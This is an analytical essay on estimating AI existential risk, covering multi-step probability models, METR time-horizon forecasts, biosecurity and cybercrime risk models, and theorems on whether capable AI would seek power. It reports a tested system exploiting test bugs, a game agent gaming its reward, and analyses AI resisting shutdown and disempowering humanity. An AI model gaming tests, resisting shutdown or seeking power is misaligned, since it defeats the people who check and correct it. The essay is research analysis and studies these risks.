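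*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay by the health economist Froolow, uses Carlsmith's steps but gives a probability distribution for each one instead of a single number. Froolow surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, asking them to assume that someone invents AGI. The questions set no deadline and excluded catastrophes that humans deliberately cause with AI. Multiplying the average answers gave an 18.7% chance of catastrophe.

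Froolow then picked one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplied the answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, and around 5% were 50% or higher. Froolow summarised the results as 1.6% and concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is low.

The results are lopsided because a high answer can't make up for a low one. Suppose a model has four steps, and for each step half the respondents say 10% and half say 90%. The 16 possible combinations of answers are equally likely. A typical one, with two high and two low answers, gives 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.8%. The average over all 16 is 6.25%, nearly eight times higher. The one combination with four high answers gives 66% and accounts for about two-thirds of that average.

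Froolow's 1.6% is a geometric mean of odds, which is much closer to the typical result than to the ordinary average. A commenter on *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* gave the ordinary average of the same results as 9.65%. Random sampling can't lower an ordinary average in this way, because the average of the products equals the product of the averages when the draws are independent. The 9.65% is still only about half of 18.7%, probably because Froolow also averaged the survey answers as odds.

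The choice between 1.6% and 9.65% depends on what the number is for. The commenter described a button that wins $80 or loses $20, where the chance of winning is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. The ordinary average of those chances is 25%, while the geometric mean of the odds corresponds to about 9%. A player who pressed a hundred such buttons would expect to win 25 times and come out $500 ahead, but a player who used 9% would refuse to press any. By the same reasoning, someone who wants the overall probability of catastrophe should use the ordinary average, 9.65%. Froolow replied that geometric means are a reasonable way to combine different people's forecasts, which is true, and that the spread of results matters more than any average.

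The spread, however, measures how much 42 respondents disagree. It would show how often the world is safe only if their answers were a good guide to the world. Picking each step's answer from a different respondent also creates combinations that nobody believes. People who expect alignment to be easy probably also expect AI to be easy to contain, and random mixing removes that connection. Froolow acknowledges that the method breaks down when the steps are correlated.

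The survey is more useful for finding where people disagree. The 14 respondents who called themselves experts gave answers close to everyone else's on most steps. They differed on whether a misbehaving AI would go on to disempower humanity, giving this an average probability of 76%, compared with 57% for the whole sample. Carlsmith and the superforecasters also disagreed most about this step. When respondents estimated the whole risk directly, their average was 23.2%, somewhat above the 18.7% from multiplying the steps. The superforecasters' direct estimate was also higher than their multiplied one. The multiple-stage fallacy would produce this gap, but so would a tendency to exaggerate the probability of a frightening outcome when estimating it all at once.

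### Values chosen to match a total

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use four probabilities. Transformative AI arrives (p₁), it takes over the most important decisions (p₂), and its goals are misaligned (p₃). If its goals are aligned to begin with, it may still be unable to correct them when circumstances change or a mistake comes to light (p₄). This gives two routes to doom:

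p(doom) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄

With all four at 50%, the routes add 12.5% and 6.25%, for a total of about 19%.

Growiec and Prettner write that, to their knowledge, nobody has asked experts to estimate these four probabilities. They therefore chose values that roughly reproduce well-known people's overall estimates, and warned readers not to attribute the values to those people. For example, they used values of 95%, 80%, 80% and 80%, which give 73%, to approximate the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate of 70%.

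Growiec and Prettner match the superforecasters' 0.38% by giving transformative AI a 20% chance and the three other steps 10% each. Changing the first two values to 80% and 2.5% also gives exactly 0.38%, as would many other combinations, so the match is no evidence for the values they chose. The 80% version is closer to what superforecasters have said elsewhere. They gave APS systems an 80% chance by 2070, and the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration, mostly superforecasters, also expected powerful AI this century. The definitions differ, but superforecasters' low figures seem to come mainly from the chances they give the later steps.

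The two versions also differ in how much the forecast would rise if everyone became certain that transformative AI was coming. It would rise fivefold in the version that starts at 20%, but only by a quarter in the version that starts at 80%. Anyone who relied on the illustrative values would expect rapid AI progress to alarm superforecasters much more than it probably will.

None of this undermines the paper's main argument, which is that even a low p(doom) would justify much more spending on safety. Growiec and Prettner decline to predict p(doom) itself. But their formula counts a permanent takeover by a benevolent AI as a good outcome. If existential catastrophe includes any permanent loss of human power, that takeover is arguably a catastrophe too, and setting all four probabilities to 50% would give a p(doom) of 25% instead of 19%.

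### Missing routes, and how many things must go right

Multiplying probabilities as Carlsmith does counts only the routes to catastrophe that pass through every step. It misses other routes, such as one in which a laboratory might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith therefore calls his estimate a lower bound, even for catastrophes from power-seeking AI before 2070, though this holds only if his six probabilities are right. He would add perhaps one or two percentage points for the routes it misses.

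Froolow's total also excludes catastrophes that people use AI to cause on purpose, which may be a much bigger omission. Respondents to his survey gave a 37.5% chance, assuming strong incentives and difficult alignment, that someone would deliberately task an AGI with actions catastrophic for humanity. The chance of a catastrophe would be lower, because the attempt might fail.

Some reviewers of Carlsmith's draft had a more basic objection, similar to the concerned group's in the adversarial collaboration. His argument lists what has to go wrong, and they thought it might be more natural to list what has to go right for humanity to survive. Carlsmith did write a version in terms of things going well, but it keeps the same structure, in which good news at any one step is enough to prevent the catastrophe.

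Both structures can be right about different parts of the same path to catastrophe. Premise 4 requires only that some deployed system does great damage. If 200 systems each had an independent 0.5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.995^200, or 63%, which is close to Carlsmith's 65%. Premise 4 would then be false only if none of the 200 systems did great damage, although catastrophe still requires all six premises to be true. In reality, the chances wouldn't be fully independent, since copies of one model would tend to fail together. Froolow's model assumes that there is only ever one AGI, and Froolow recognises that it misdescribes the risk if containing one system doesn't mean containing the next.

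Whether people get a second chance after a failure matters most. Carlsmith expects that they often will, because early systems would fail in smaller ways and people would respond. Growiec and Prettner assume that once a misaligned AI has taken over, it won't let anyone switch it off or reprogram it. These views are compatible, because Carlsmith is describing failures that happen before a takeover. The dispute about doom and survival is therefore mostly about how much warning there would be, which is also what divides people over premise 5.

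### What a model adds when its inputs are judgements

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor use a Sherlock Holmes story to illustrate what a reliable model can do. Holmes says he has exactly a two-thirds chance of catching a suspect. He can be this precise because he has worked out that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon, one after another, for a jewel hidden in one of them. That theory gives him both the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Carlsmith has no tested theory of AI from which to derive his 40% for premise 5, or most of his other numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the 5% he gets by multiplying his numbers is therefore no more reliable than the judgements behind them.

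The model is still useful for comparing judgements. If Carlsmith and the superforecasters had published only their totals of 5% and 1%, readers wouldn't know that they largely agree about the chance of a trillion-dollar failure but disagree about the chance of recovering from it. A researcher who wants to narrow the gap can now study how companies and governments contain failing systems, rather than whether APS systems will arrive. Splitting the forecast also exposes answers that seem inconsistent. The superforecasters gave APS systems an 80% chance by 2070 but AGI only 40%, and Carlsmith wonders whether the difference in definitions is large enough to explain that.

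Some of the steps will also have visible results long before anyone knows whether humanity survives. If APS systems are in wide use by 2050 and none has made a serious attempt to gain power, forecasters should lower their estimates for premises 3 and 4. They can do this without redoing the whole forecast, and anyone can check whether they lowered them. Growiec and Prettner worked backwards from the totals to get their illustrative values, so those values don't help in this way.

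Narayanan and Kapoor add that no model can estimate the probability that the model itself is wrong, so they argue that any forecast which allows for such errors must be partly a guess. The possibility of error also makes very low products less reassuring. Suppose someone accepts the superforecasters' 0.2% but sees a 10% chance that the six steps misdescribe the danger, in which case the risk would be 5%. The forecast then becomes 0.9 × 0.2% + 0.1 × 5% ≈ 0.7%, and most of it comes from the possibility that the model is wrong.

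## Models with measured inputs

Carlsmith relied on judgment for most of his probabilities because nobody could measure what he was asking about. Other researchers have modeled narrower questions for which some data exist: when AI will be able to do certain kinds of work, and how much it adds to the risk of an epidemic and to losses from cybercrime. None of these models calculates the chance of an existential catastrophe, but each reduces the guesswork in estimating it.

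### Task length as a measure of ability

Many forecasts of when AI will become highly capable rely on the time horizon, a measure that the testing organisation METR introduced in 2025. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled professionals on a set of software tasks and gave the same tasks to AI systems. A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds in half of its attempts. A two-hour horizon describes how hard the task is, and the system usually finishes in much less than two hours.

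METR finds the horizon by fitting a curve to each system's results. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write it as

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

where p is the chance of success and t is the time a person needs. A more able system has a higher α, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β). The release date plays no part in this calculation. It comes in afterwards, when METR plots the horizons of successive systems against their dates and measures how long they take to double.

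Kwa and colleagues found that the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They predicted that if the trend continued and applied to real work, within five years AI would be able to do many software tasks that take a person a month. In January 2026, METR enlarged the task set from 170 to 228 and again found a doubling time of about seven months for the whole period. The doubling time was 131 days for systems released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

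The choice between these trends matters more than the exact horizon of any one system. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had an estimated horizon of 320 minutes. A working month of 167 hours is about 31 times as long, or five doublings. At 89 days per doubling, AI would reach month-long tasks in February 2027, and at 196 days it would do so in July 2028. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which cut the estimated horizons of recent systems by up to 20%. That correction moves either date by only a month or two.

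Both dates are based on the assumption that whatever has driven the trend will continue. One driver is computing power. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for leading language models grows fivefold each year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) combines a model in which horizons depend on compute with OpenAI's projections of its future compute. It forecasts large delays in some cases. For example, AI would reach 80% reliability on month-long tasks seven years later than the simple trend implies.

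### The limits of the newest measurements

The best systems are nearly too capable for the test to measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes its results, has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those and estimated the lengths of the other 26. If those estimates are consistently too long or too short, the apparent acceleration in 2025 could be partly an error.

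Cheating is a newer problem. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the system often exploited bugs in the test or used methods that the task ruled out. Its estimated horizon was 11.3 hours if those attempts counted as failures, 71 hours (95% confidence interval 13 to 11,400) if they were left out, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considers none of these numbers a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to conclude that the system wasn't far ahead of its rivals.

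Nguyen and Fithian found a different problem in METR's data. Tasks don't get steadily harder for AI as they get longer for people. Difficulty barely changes between about 2 and 30 minutes, so an AI system's horizon can grow from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4o, from 2024, had a horizon of about five minutes, so some of the fast growth since then may have come from systems improving within this easier range. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

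Horizons also depend on the kind of work. METR (2026) reports that they are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by looking at the screen than for software tasks. The software tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that nobody has fully written down. A month-long horizon would therefore not show that AI can replace an employee for a month.

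### A date for automated coding

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, uses these trends to forecast the dates of AI milestones in its *AI Futures Model* (2025). The first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model next estimates how soon AI will match the best researchers at choosing what to investigate, and how quickly it will then improve itself into superintelligence. The *AI Futures Model* bases only some of its parameters on data and describes the rest as "intuitive guesses".

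The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) changed both measured inputs and inputs set by judgment. Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. They had added METR's new task set and three new systems, and they shortened their estimates of the horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland). Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the horizon an Automated Coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He had no measurement of the required horizon, and at his doubling time the change removes about six months from a simple extrapolation.

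Another parameter set by judgment, how much easier each doubling of the time horizon is than the last, has a much larger effect. The group expects doublings to get easier because an AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, but there is little data on how much easier. METR notes that changing this parameter alone can move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050.

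By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had added two more ways to set the date. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The group's favourite uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. In the simplest version, the uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is now 2, that an Automated Coder corresponds to 20, and that the doubling time is five months, so the wait is

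5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

which gives the spring of 2028. But his starting value of 2 is a compromise between conflicting evidence. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thinks is too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an internal survey at Anthropic in April 2026, the average was 4. Starting from 1.04 with his other values unchanged gives the spring of 2030, and starting from 4 gives the autumn of 2027.

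The doubling time has weaker support. The figure from Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which would mean a doubling about every two months. But the first figure is a median from a survey of some of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the second is a geometric mean from a later survey. Kokotajlo settled on five months after correcting for one unusually strong model and partly deferring to colleagues who thought progress was slower.

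Sorted by what they rest on, the main inputs look like this:

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time of horizons since 2024 | 89 days | fitted to test results |
| Growth of revenue with capability | tenfold per 15 points on Epoch AI's index | fitted to past revenue |
| Present coding uplift | 2 | judged from conflicting studies |
| Doubling time of uplift minus one | 5 months | staff surveys, adjusted by judgement |
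| Uplift of an Automated Coder | 20 | model output, adjusted by judgement |
| Horizon an Automated Coder needs | 1 year at 80% reliability | judgement |
| How much easier each doubling becomes | no settled value | judgement |

The three methods give similar dates, and Kokotajlo takes this as some reason for more confidence. It is a weak reason, because the same people chose the inputs that required judgment for all three. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, although Lifland had seen the output of the simple uplift model before he set his uplift values. The forecasters also adjust the final output. The third forecaster, Brendan Halstead, thought his 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was too confident and lowered it to 60%.

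A model's structure can matter as much as its inputs. When the group rebuilt the model in December 2025, its median date for full automation of coding became three to five years later. Most of the change came from better modeling of how AI speeds up AI research, and the group said this improvement had changed its views more than the new evidence had.

Hardly anything can be measured about what happens after the Automated Coder. Whether AI would then improve itself faster and faster depends on how quickly its research judgement improves and how quickly new ideas become harder to find. In 38% of the December version's simulations, better research judgement alone made each doubling of research speed take less time than the last. Kokotajlo trusted this part of the model less than the dates. Since August, the group has also assumed in its forecasts that nobody slows AI down on purpose, so they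 aren't forecasts of what will actually happen.

### Biological misuse

Other models start from a particular harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028, first overall and then assuming that AI had reached certain abilities. The median expert's answers were:

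| Assumption | Annual risk |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with protected AI models and mandatory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

Researchers can measure whether an AI system passes the virology test, but the increase from 0.3% to 1.5% is a judgement about what passing would mean. The 0.3% baseline has to average over the cases where AI passes and where it doesn't. If p is the chance of passing, p × 1.5% can't be more than 0.3%, so someone who gave both medians must have put p at 20% or less. OpenAI's o3 had already matched the virologists by April 2025, though most participants expected this to happen after 2030.

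If people reacted as the experts' conditional forecasts implied, forecasts should then have risen towards 1.5%. The institute later surveyed 77 other superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists, and their median forecast for 2028 was still 0.3%, even though this survey also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage. The second group may have been less worried from the start, or may have expected safeguards to work. Or people may overestimate how much a future test result will alarm them.

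The institute ran the second survey alongside a randomised trial, run by the non-profit Active Site, of whether AI helps novices in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the trial's results. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with little experience of biology, spent eight weeks on tasks relevant to making a virus. Seventy-six could use only the internet, and the other 77 could also use AI models from mid-2025, some with their biological safeguards removed.

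Five people in the internet group (6.6%) and four in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, and the difference was not statistically significant. With so few successes, the trial can't rule out a moderate effect. By a standard approximation, the success rate with AI could be anywhere from about a fifth of the rate without it to nearly three times that rate. But the trial is strong evidence against the forecasts that Parry, Williams and colleagues collected beforehand and reported in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast for the AI group was 27%, or about 21 people.

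This is the most direct evidence so far on a step that earlier forecasts had to guess, but it covers only one kind of user and one generation of models. It doesn't show whether AI helps trained biologists, who start much closer to being able to cause harm, and AI models have improved since mid-2025.

The result only slightly changed forecasts of an actual outbreak. Of the 65 people who answered again after seeing it, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues also asked about a hypothetical later trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without. The median rose to 0.7%, so a fivefold gain in laboratory success roughly doubled the estimated risk. That is plausible because lack of skill is only one obstacle to causing an outbreak. Few people want to cause an epidemic, and the definition of an outbreak also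 includes laboratory accidents, which may have nothing to do with AI or novices. But nobody has measured how an increase in novices' skill changes the number of outbreaks.

### Losses from cybercrime

Cybercrime should be easier to model because attacks happen constantly and leave records of their costs. SaferAI, a non-profit that works on managing AI risks, and its co-authors have built models that connect those costs to AI test scores. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) presents the models, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) explains the method.

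Each model covers one type of attack, such as ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. It splits the expected loss into the number of attackers, how often each attacks, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage if it does. Data on past attacks help set the starting values. Experts then estimate how each factor would change if criminals had an AI system that could solve problems up to a given difficulty on Cybench or BountyBench, two tests of hacking ability.

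As an invented example, suppose 100 criminal groups each attack 20 companies a year, one attack in ten succeeds, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The expected loss is 100 × 20 × 0.1 × $200,000 = $40 million a year. If the experts think AI with a certain test score would lead to 20% more groups, 50% more attacks per group and a 30% higher success rate, the expected loss rises to 1.2 × 1.5 × 1.3 × $40 million, or about $94 million. The test scores and past losses come from data, and the experts use judgement to link them. According to the methodology paper, a direct formula from scores to losses isn't feasible because the connection is too complex. The experts therefore have to infer what else an AI system could do if it could solve the test problems.

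Experts give a range for each estimate as well as a best guess. A computer draws a value from each range, calculates the loss and repeats this many times to produce a spread of possible losses. The width of the spread depends on whether the errors in the estimates are related. If the loss is the product of four factors, each of which could be twice or half the best guess, independent errors partly cancel and leave the loss uncertain by roughly a factor of four either way. If all four are wrong by that much in the same direction, the loss is off by a factor of 16. This could easily happen if the experts misjudge how well test scores reflect real hacking, since that mistake would affect every factor.

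Recruiting experts for every factor is expensive, so SaferAI also used language models as simulated experts. On the probabilities in the ransomware model, their estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. The models' estimates tended to match those of the more cautious humans, so they may underestimate the total risk. They were also less consistent than the human estimates, sometimes implying that an AI able to solve a harder problem would help criminals less than one able to solve only an easier problem.

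If language models gave nearly the same estimates as human experts, they would be a cheap substitute for expert panels, but both could still be wrong. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a report on a workshop about AI risk models, describes calibration against real outcomes as an unresolved challenge and notes that groups of human experts disagree with one another. With cyber models, researchers could at least test the estimates by publishing a forecast of next year's ransomware losses and comparing it with the recorded total, though they would still have to work out how much of any change in losses was due to AI.

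### The steps nobody has measured

The models stop well short of an existential catastrophe:

| Model | Final output | What remains before existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | dates for the Automated Coder and superintelligence | whether such systems would seek power, and whether people could stop them |
| Forecasting Research Institute | annual chance of an epidemic that kills over 100,000 | how much worse the epidemic could become, and whether humanity would recover |
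| *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* | yearly loss from one type of attack | how financial damage would turn into a permanent loss of human power |

An epidemic would have to kill over 800 million people to count as a global catastrophe, more than 8,000 times the 100,000 in the survey. Multiplying the 0.3% by a guess about how often an epidemic grows that large would be as unreliable as extrapolating from past terrorist attacks to one that kills everyone. The cyber models include no route to extinction unless someone adds one, such as an attack that disables power and food supplies for a long time, or an AI system that steals money to fund its own expansion.

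The dates are more relevant to the main dispute, but both sides of the adversarial collaboration already expected powerful AI this century, and certainty about its arrival would do little to settle their disagreement. If everyone became sure that the systems Carlsmith describes will be possible by 2070, the gap between his total and the product of the superforecasters' medians would grow, because his total would rise from 5.1% to 7.9% and theirs from 0.21% to 0.26%.

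Timing could still affect the forecasts, because the LEAP experts thought rapid progress would make a global catastrophe much more likely. Someone who shares that view and becomes convinced that AI will automate its own research by 2028 should raise their estimate of the risk. A sceptic who thinks AI will stay under control however fast it progresses has no reason to do so, even if the date is accurate.

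## The argument that capable AI would seek resources and power

The main argument that people might not be able to control highly capable AI is that an AI with almost any goal could pursue it better if it had more resources and nobody could switch it off. This argument, called the instrumental convergence thesis, doesn't require the AI to hate anyone. Carlsmith relied on it for two of his premises, that safe systems will be much harder to build than unsafe ones and that some deployed systems will seek power.

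### From an unintended goal to a loss of control

The argument has four steps: an AI system acquires a goal that its designers did not intend, it tries to secure resources and continued operation because they would help it achieve that goal, it is capable enough to succeed even though people resist, and people permanently lose control. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, recall an example from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which a machine told to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics, turns the planet and everyone on it into computing hardware. The task is harmless in itself, but it doesn't limit what the machine may do to complete it.

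Stephen Omohundro set out an early version of the argument in 2008, but later writers usually quote the version in Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Bostrom, a philosopher, combined two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, so a very intelligent system need not care about people. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that intelligent systems with very different final goals would still share some intermediate ones. Bostrom listed preserving themselves, keeping their goals unchanged, improving their own thinking, developing better technology and acquiring more resources. Carlsmith treated such things as forms of power, which he thought useful for accomplishing objectives "almost by definition".

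Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that Bostrom goes from claiming that resources and power would be useful to an AI to claiming that the AI would pursue them. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve his goals, but he isn't trying to become one, because it would take too much time and he would probably fail. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that he is glad to receive a salary but wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An argument for catastrophe has to show that AI systems would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently, which is a much stronger claim than that they would want some power.

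### Three outcomes against one

Suppose an AI can either let its operators switch it off, which leads to one final outcome, or keep running, which lets it choose among three others. Since nobody knows its goal, we can draw a reward for each of the four outcomes independently from the same continuous distribution, which makes the chance of a tie zero. Each outcome is then equally likely to have the highest reward, so the probability that the best outcome requires the AI to keep running is three in four. If running gave it 99 outcomes to choose from instead of three, the probability would be 99 in 100. The AI keeps running because it can probably reach the outcome it most wants only by doing so, even though it places no value on survival itself.

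Turner and colleagues proved a more general result that doesn't require random rewards. They take any set of rewards and consider every way of reassigning them among the outcomes. If the rewards are 10, 5, 2 and 0, there are 24 ways to assign them to four outcomes, and in 18 of these the 10 goes to an outcome that requires continuing to run. Under certain conditions, if the options available after one choice include a copy of those available after another, at least half of the reassignments favour the choice with more options. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli showed that the share is at least three-quarters in a small environment much like this example. They suggested that in the video game Pac-Man, a richer environment, perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best to die immediately.

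In these theorems, Turner and colleagues measure the power of a position by how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals. If each state's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state gets 1/2 on average. An agent that can settle in whichever of two states it prefers gets 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. Power in this sense need not come at anyone else's expense.

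The proofs also assume that the agent always finds the best possible plan, that its world has a finite number of states, all of which it can observe, and that its rewards depend only on which states it visits. They treat shutdown as a state the agent can't leave. The theorem that applies most widely is about agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. In the claim about "most" rewards, every reassignment of the rewards counts equally, although designers are trying to specify good ones.

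Turner and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They expect their main conclusions to carry over to less perfect agents, but they haven't proved it. They also conjecture that the results on avoiding shutdown extend to accumulating resources at the expense of others. They write that they don't yet formally understand if, when or why agents that seek power in their sense tend to disempower others. The worry about human extinction depends on that conjecture, so the proofs support the argument only up to the point where an AI prefers to keep running.

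### Whether counting goals predicts behaviour

Thorstad tests the theorems by replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a closed network of harmless states where the AI can count sheep in many different ways but can never leave. If Dreamland contains 97 final outcomes and the outside world contains three, then by the same reasoning the best outcome is in Dreamland 97 times in 100. Either developers can make AI safe by adding enough harmless outcomes, or the number of outcomes is a poor guide to what an AI will choose.

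Thorstad has some sympathy for the reply that a sophisticated AI would see that all the ways of counting sheep are much alike and value them similarly. An AI with a goal in the outside world, such as making steel, would presumably treat all of Dreamland as equivalent to being switched off. But this reply assumes something about what the AI wants, and the theorems were supposed to work without such an assumption. The assumption may well be true of systems that companies train to get things done, but supporting it requires evidence about those systems, which counting outcomes can't provide.

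He also doubts that reassigned rewards describe goals an AI could easily have had. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers produces a robber, but it doesn't follow that he only narrowly avoided becoming one. If blackmail and murder are added to his options, many more reassignments make him a criminal, but he is no more dangerous than before. He learned his values, and he thinks a superintelligent AI could likewise learn that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity, even if its capacity for moral learning were far from perfect.

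Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They accept that designers try to choose good rewards, but say it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. Both positions are reasonable, but they rest on different views of how training works, which the theorems don't model.

Gallow also starts from randomly selected desires, but gets much weaker results. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, who may care about everything that happens and not just the final outcome. For example, she might want to calculate digits of π and prefer not to interrupt the calculation to repurpose humanity's atoms. In a single choice between two acts, random desires are equally likely to favour either. When further choices follow, Gallow finds that Sia is somewhat more likely to pick acts that leave less to chance, to keep her present desires, and to pick acts that allow more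 choices later, which is another form of the three-in-four result.

These biases don't amount to a drive for survival or resources. Gallow gives Sia a choice between a safe option that ends the game and a round of Russian roulette. The roulette has a one-in-six chance of killing her, but if she survives, she gets the same choice again. Many more of her possible plans begin with the roulette, so if her desires are random, she will probably play. Improving her own intelligence may also leave more to chance, because she can't predict what she will decide afterwards. Even the bias towards keeping her desires is open to dispute. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Southan, Ward and Semler, argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

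Sia, the agent in Gallow's argument, is stranger than any system a company would want to build. Her desires about one possible future are unrelated to her desires about any other, so she is as likely to enjoy Russian roulette as to avoid it. A system trained to pass software tests probably cares more about passing than about how it passes, which would make computing power and continued operation more useful to it than they are to Sia. But training could also give it a strong aversion to harming people. Gallow concludes that predicting the danger requires empirical work on what desires future systems are likely to have.

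### How much power, and at what risk

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends part of the thesis against Gallow and against earlier objections in Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). Tarsney assumes only that an agent maximises expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. He counts an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for those outcomes. If one option allows everything another does, and also lets the agent shift the odds further in every direction, any agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes will choose it. Such an agent will even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get it.

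Survival usually fits this description, because a living agent can normally get the same result as a dead one by doing nothing. Money and computing power fit it roughly. But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no ranking of options by power can predict all of these choices.

Suppose an agent faces ten possible outcomes and has two options. The first lets it rule out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 25% and leaves the others at about 8.3% each. An agent that dreads one outcome and is content with the others will choose the first option. An agent that wants only one outcome will choose the second, because it gives that outcome a 25% chance instead of about 11%. Neither option is simply more powerful, so an observer who knows nothing about the agent's goal can't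 predict its choice.

Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence predicts much more about an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near-certainty. Almost any goal would make such power attractive, unless the agent already expects to do very well without it or trying to get it has very large downsides. If AI systems instead have many rivals, as powerful people do now, seeking power is risky and closes off other options, so instrumental convergence may predict little about what they will do.

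The earlier example can be extended to show how much the chance of success matters. Suppose the AI can accept one certain outcome, or try to gain a free choice among three others and receive a reward of 0 if it fails. The rewards are again independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. If q is the chance of success, the AI will try whenever q times the best of the three rewards is greater than the certain reward, and the probability of that is

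q × 3/4

In this example, an AI certain of success tries to take control 75% of the time, one with a 50% chance of success tries 37.5% of the time, and one with a 10% chance tries 7.5% of the time. If the AI could gain a thousand possible outcomes instead of three, the last figure would rise only to about 10%. A weak AI would therefore usually leave people in charge whatever its goal, so its good behaviour would be poor evidence of how a much stronger AI would behave. The numbers would change if the AI particularly disliked the outcome it was sure to get by not trying, such as the end of its project.

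Tarsney leaves open whether an AI that gains power must take it from people. If each person in a group of friends would accept any pizza topping another suggested, each has absolute power over the pizza as he defines power, and nobody loses anything. He expects one agent's gain in power to reduce other agents' power, at least partly, when they want different things and won't defer to one another. Thorstad similarly argues that an AI's resistance to being switched off doesn't show that it is trying to disempower humanity, though it would make the AI harder to stop if it were.

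For an AI with a single goal, unlimited patience and a good chance of winning, the only reliable way to prevent a shutdown is plausibly to disempower everyone who could order one. But an AI might instead stay useful enough that people want to keep it running, and fighting humanity could be its riskiest option. Tarsney is unsure how much weight to give the overall argument, partly because it isn't yet clear whether undesirable tendencies will be hard to train out. He also notes that even a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about.

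### What researchers had observed by 2023

In October 2023, Rose Hadshar's *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* examined the evidence for each step of the argument. She found strong evidence for specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the literal goal its designers set but not what they meant. In one case, OpenAI trained an agent to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for hitting targets along the course. The agent drove in circles, crashing and catching fire, because this earned more points than finishing the race. The review linked to a collection of more than 70 cases, mostly from games and simulations.

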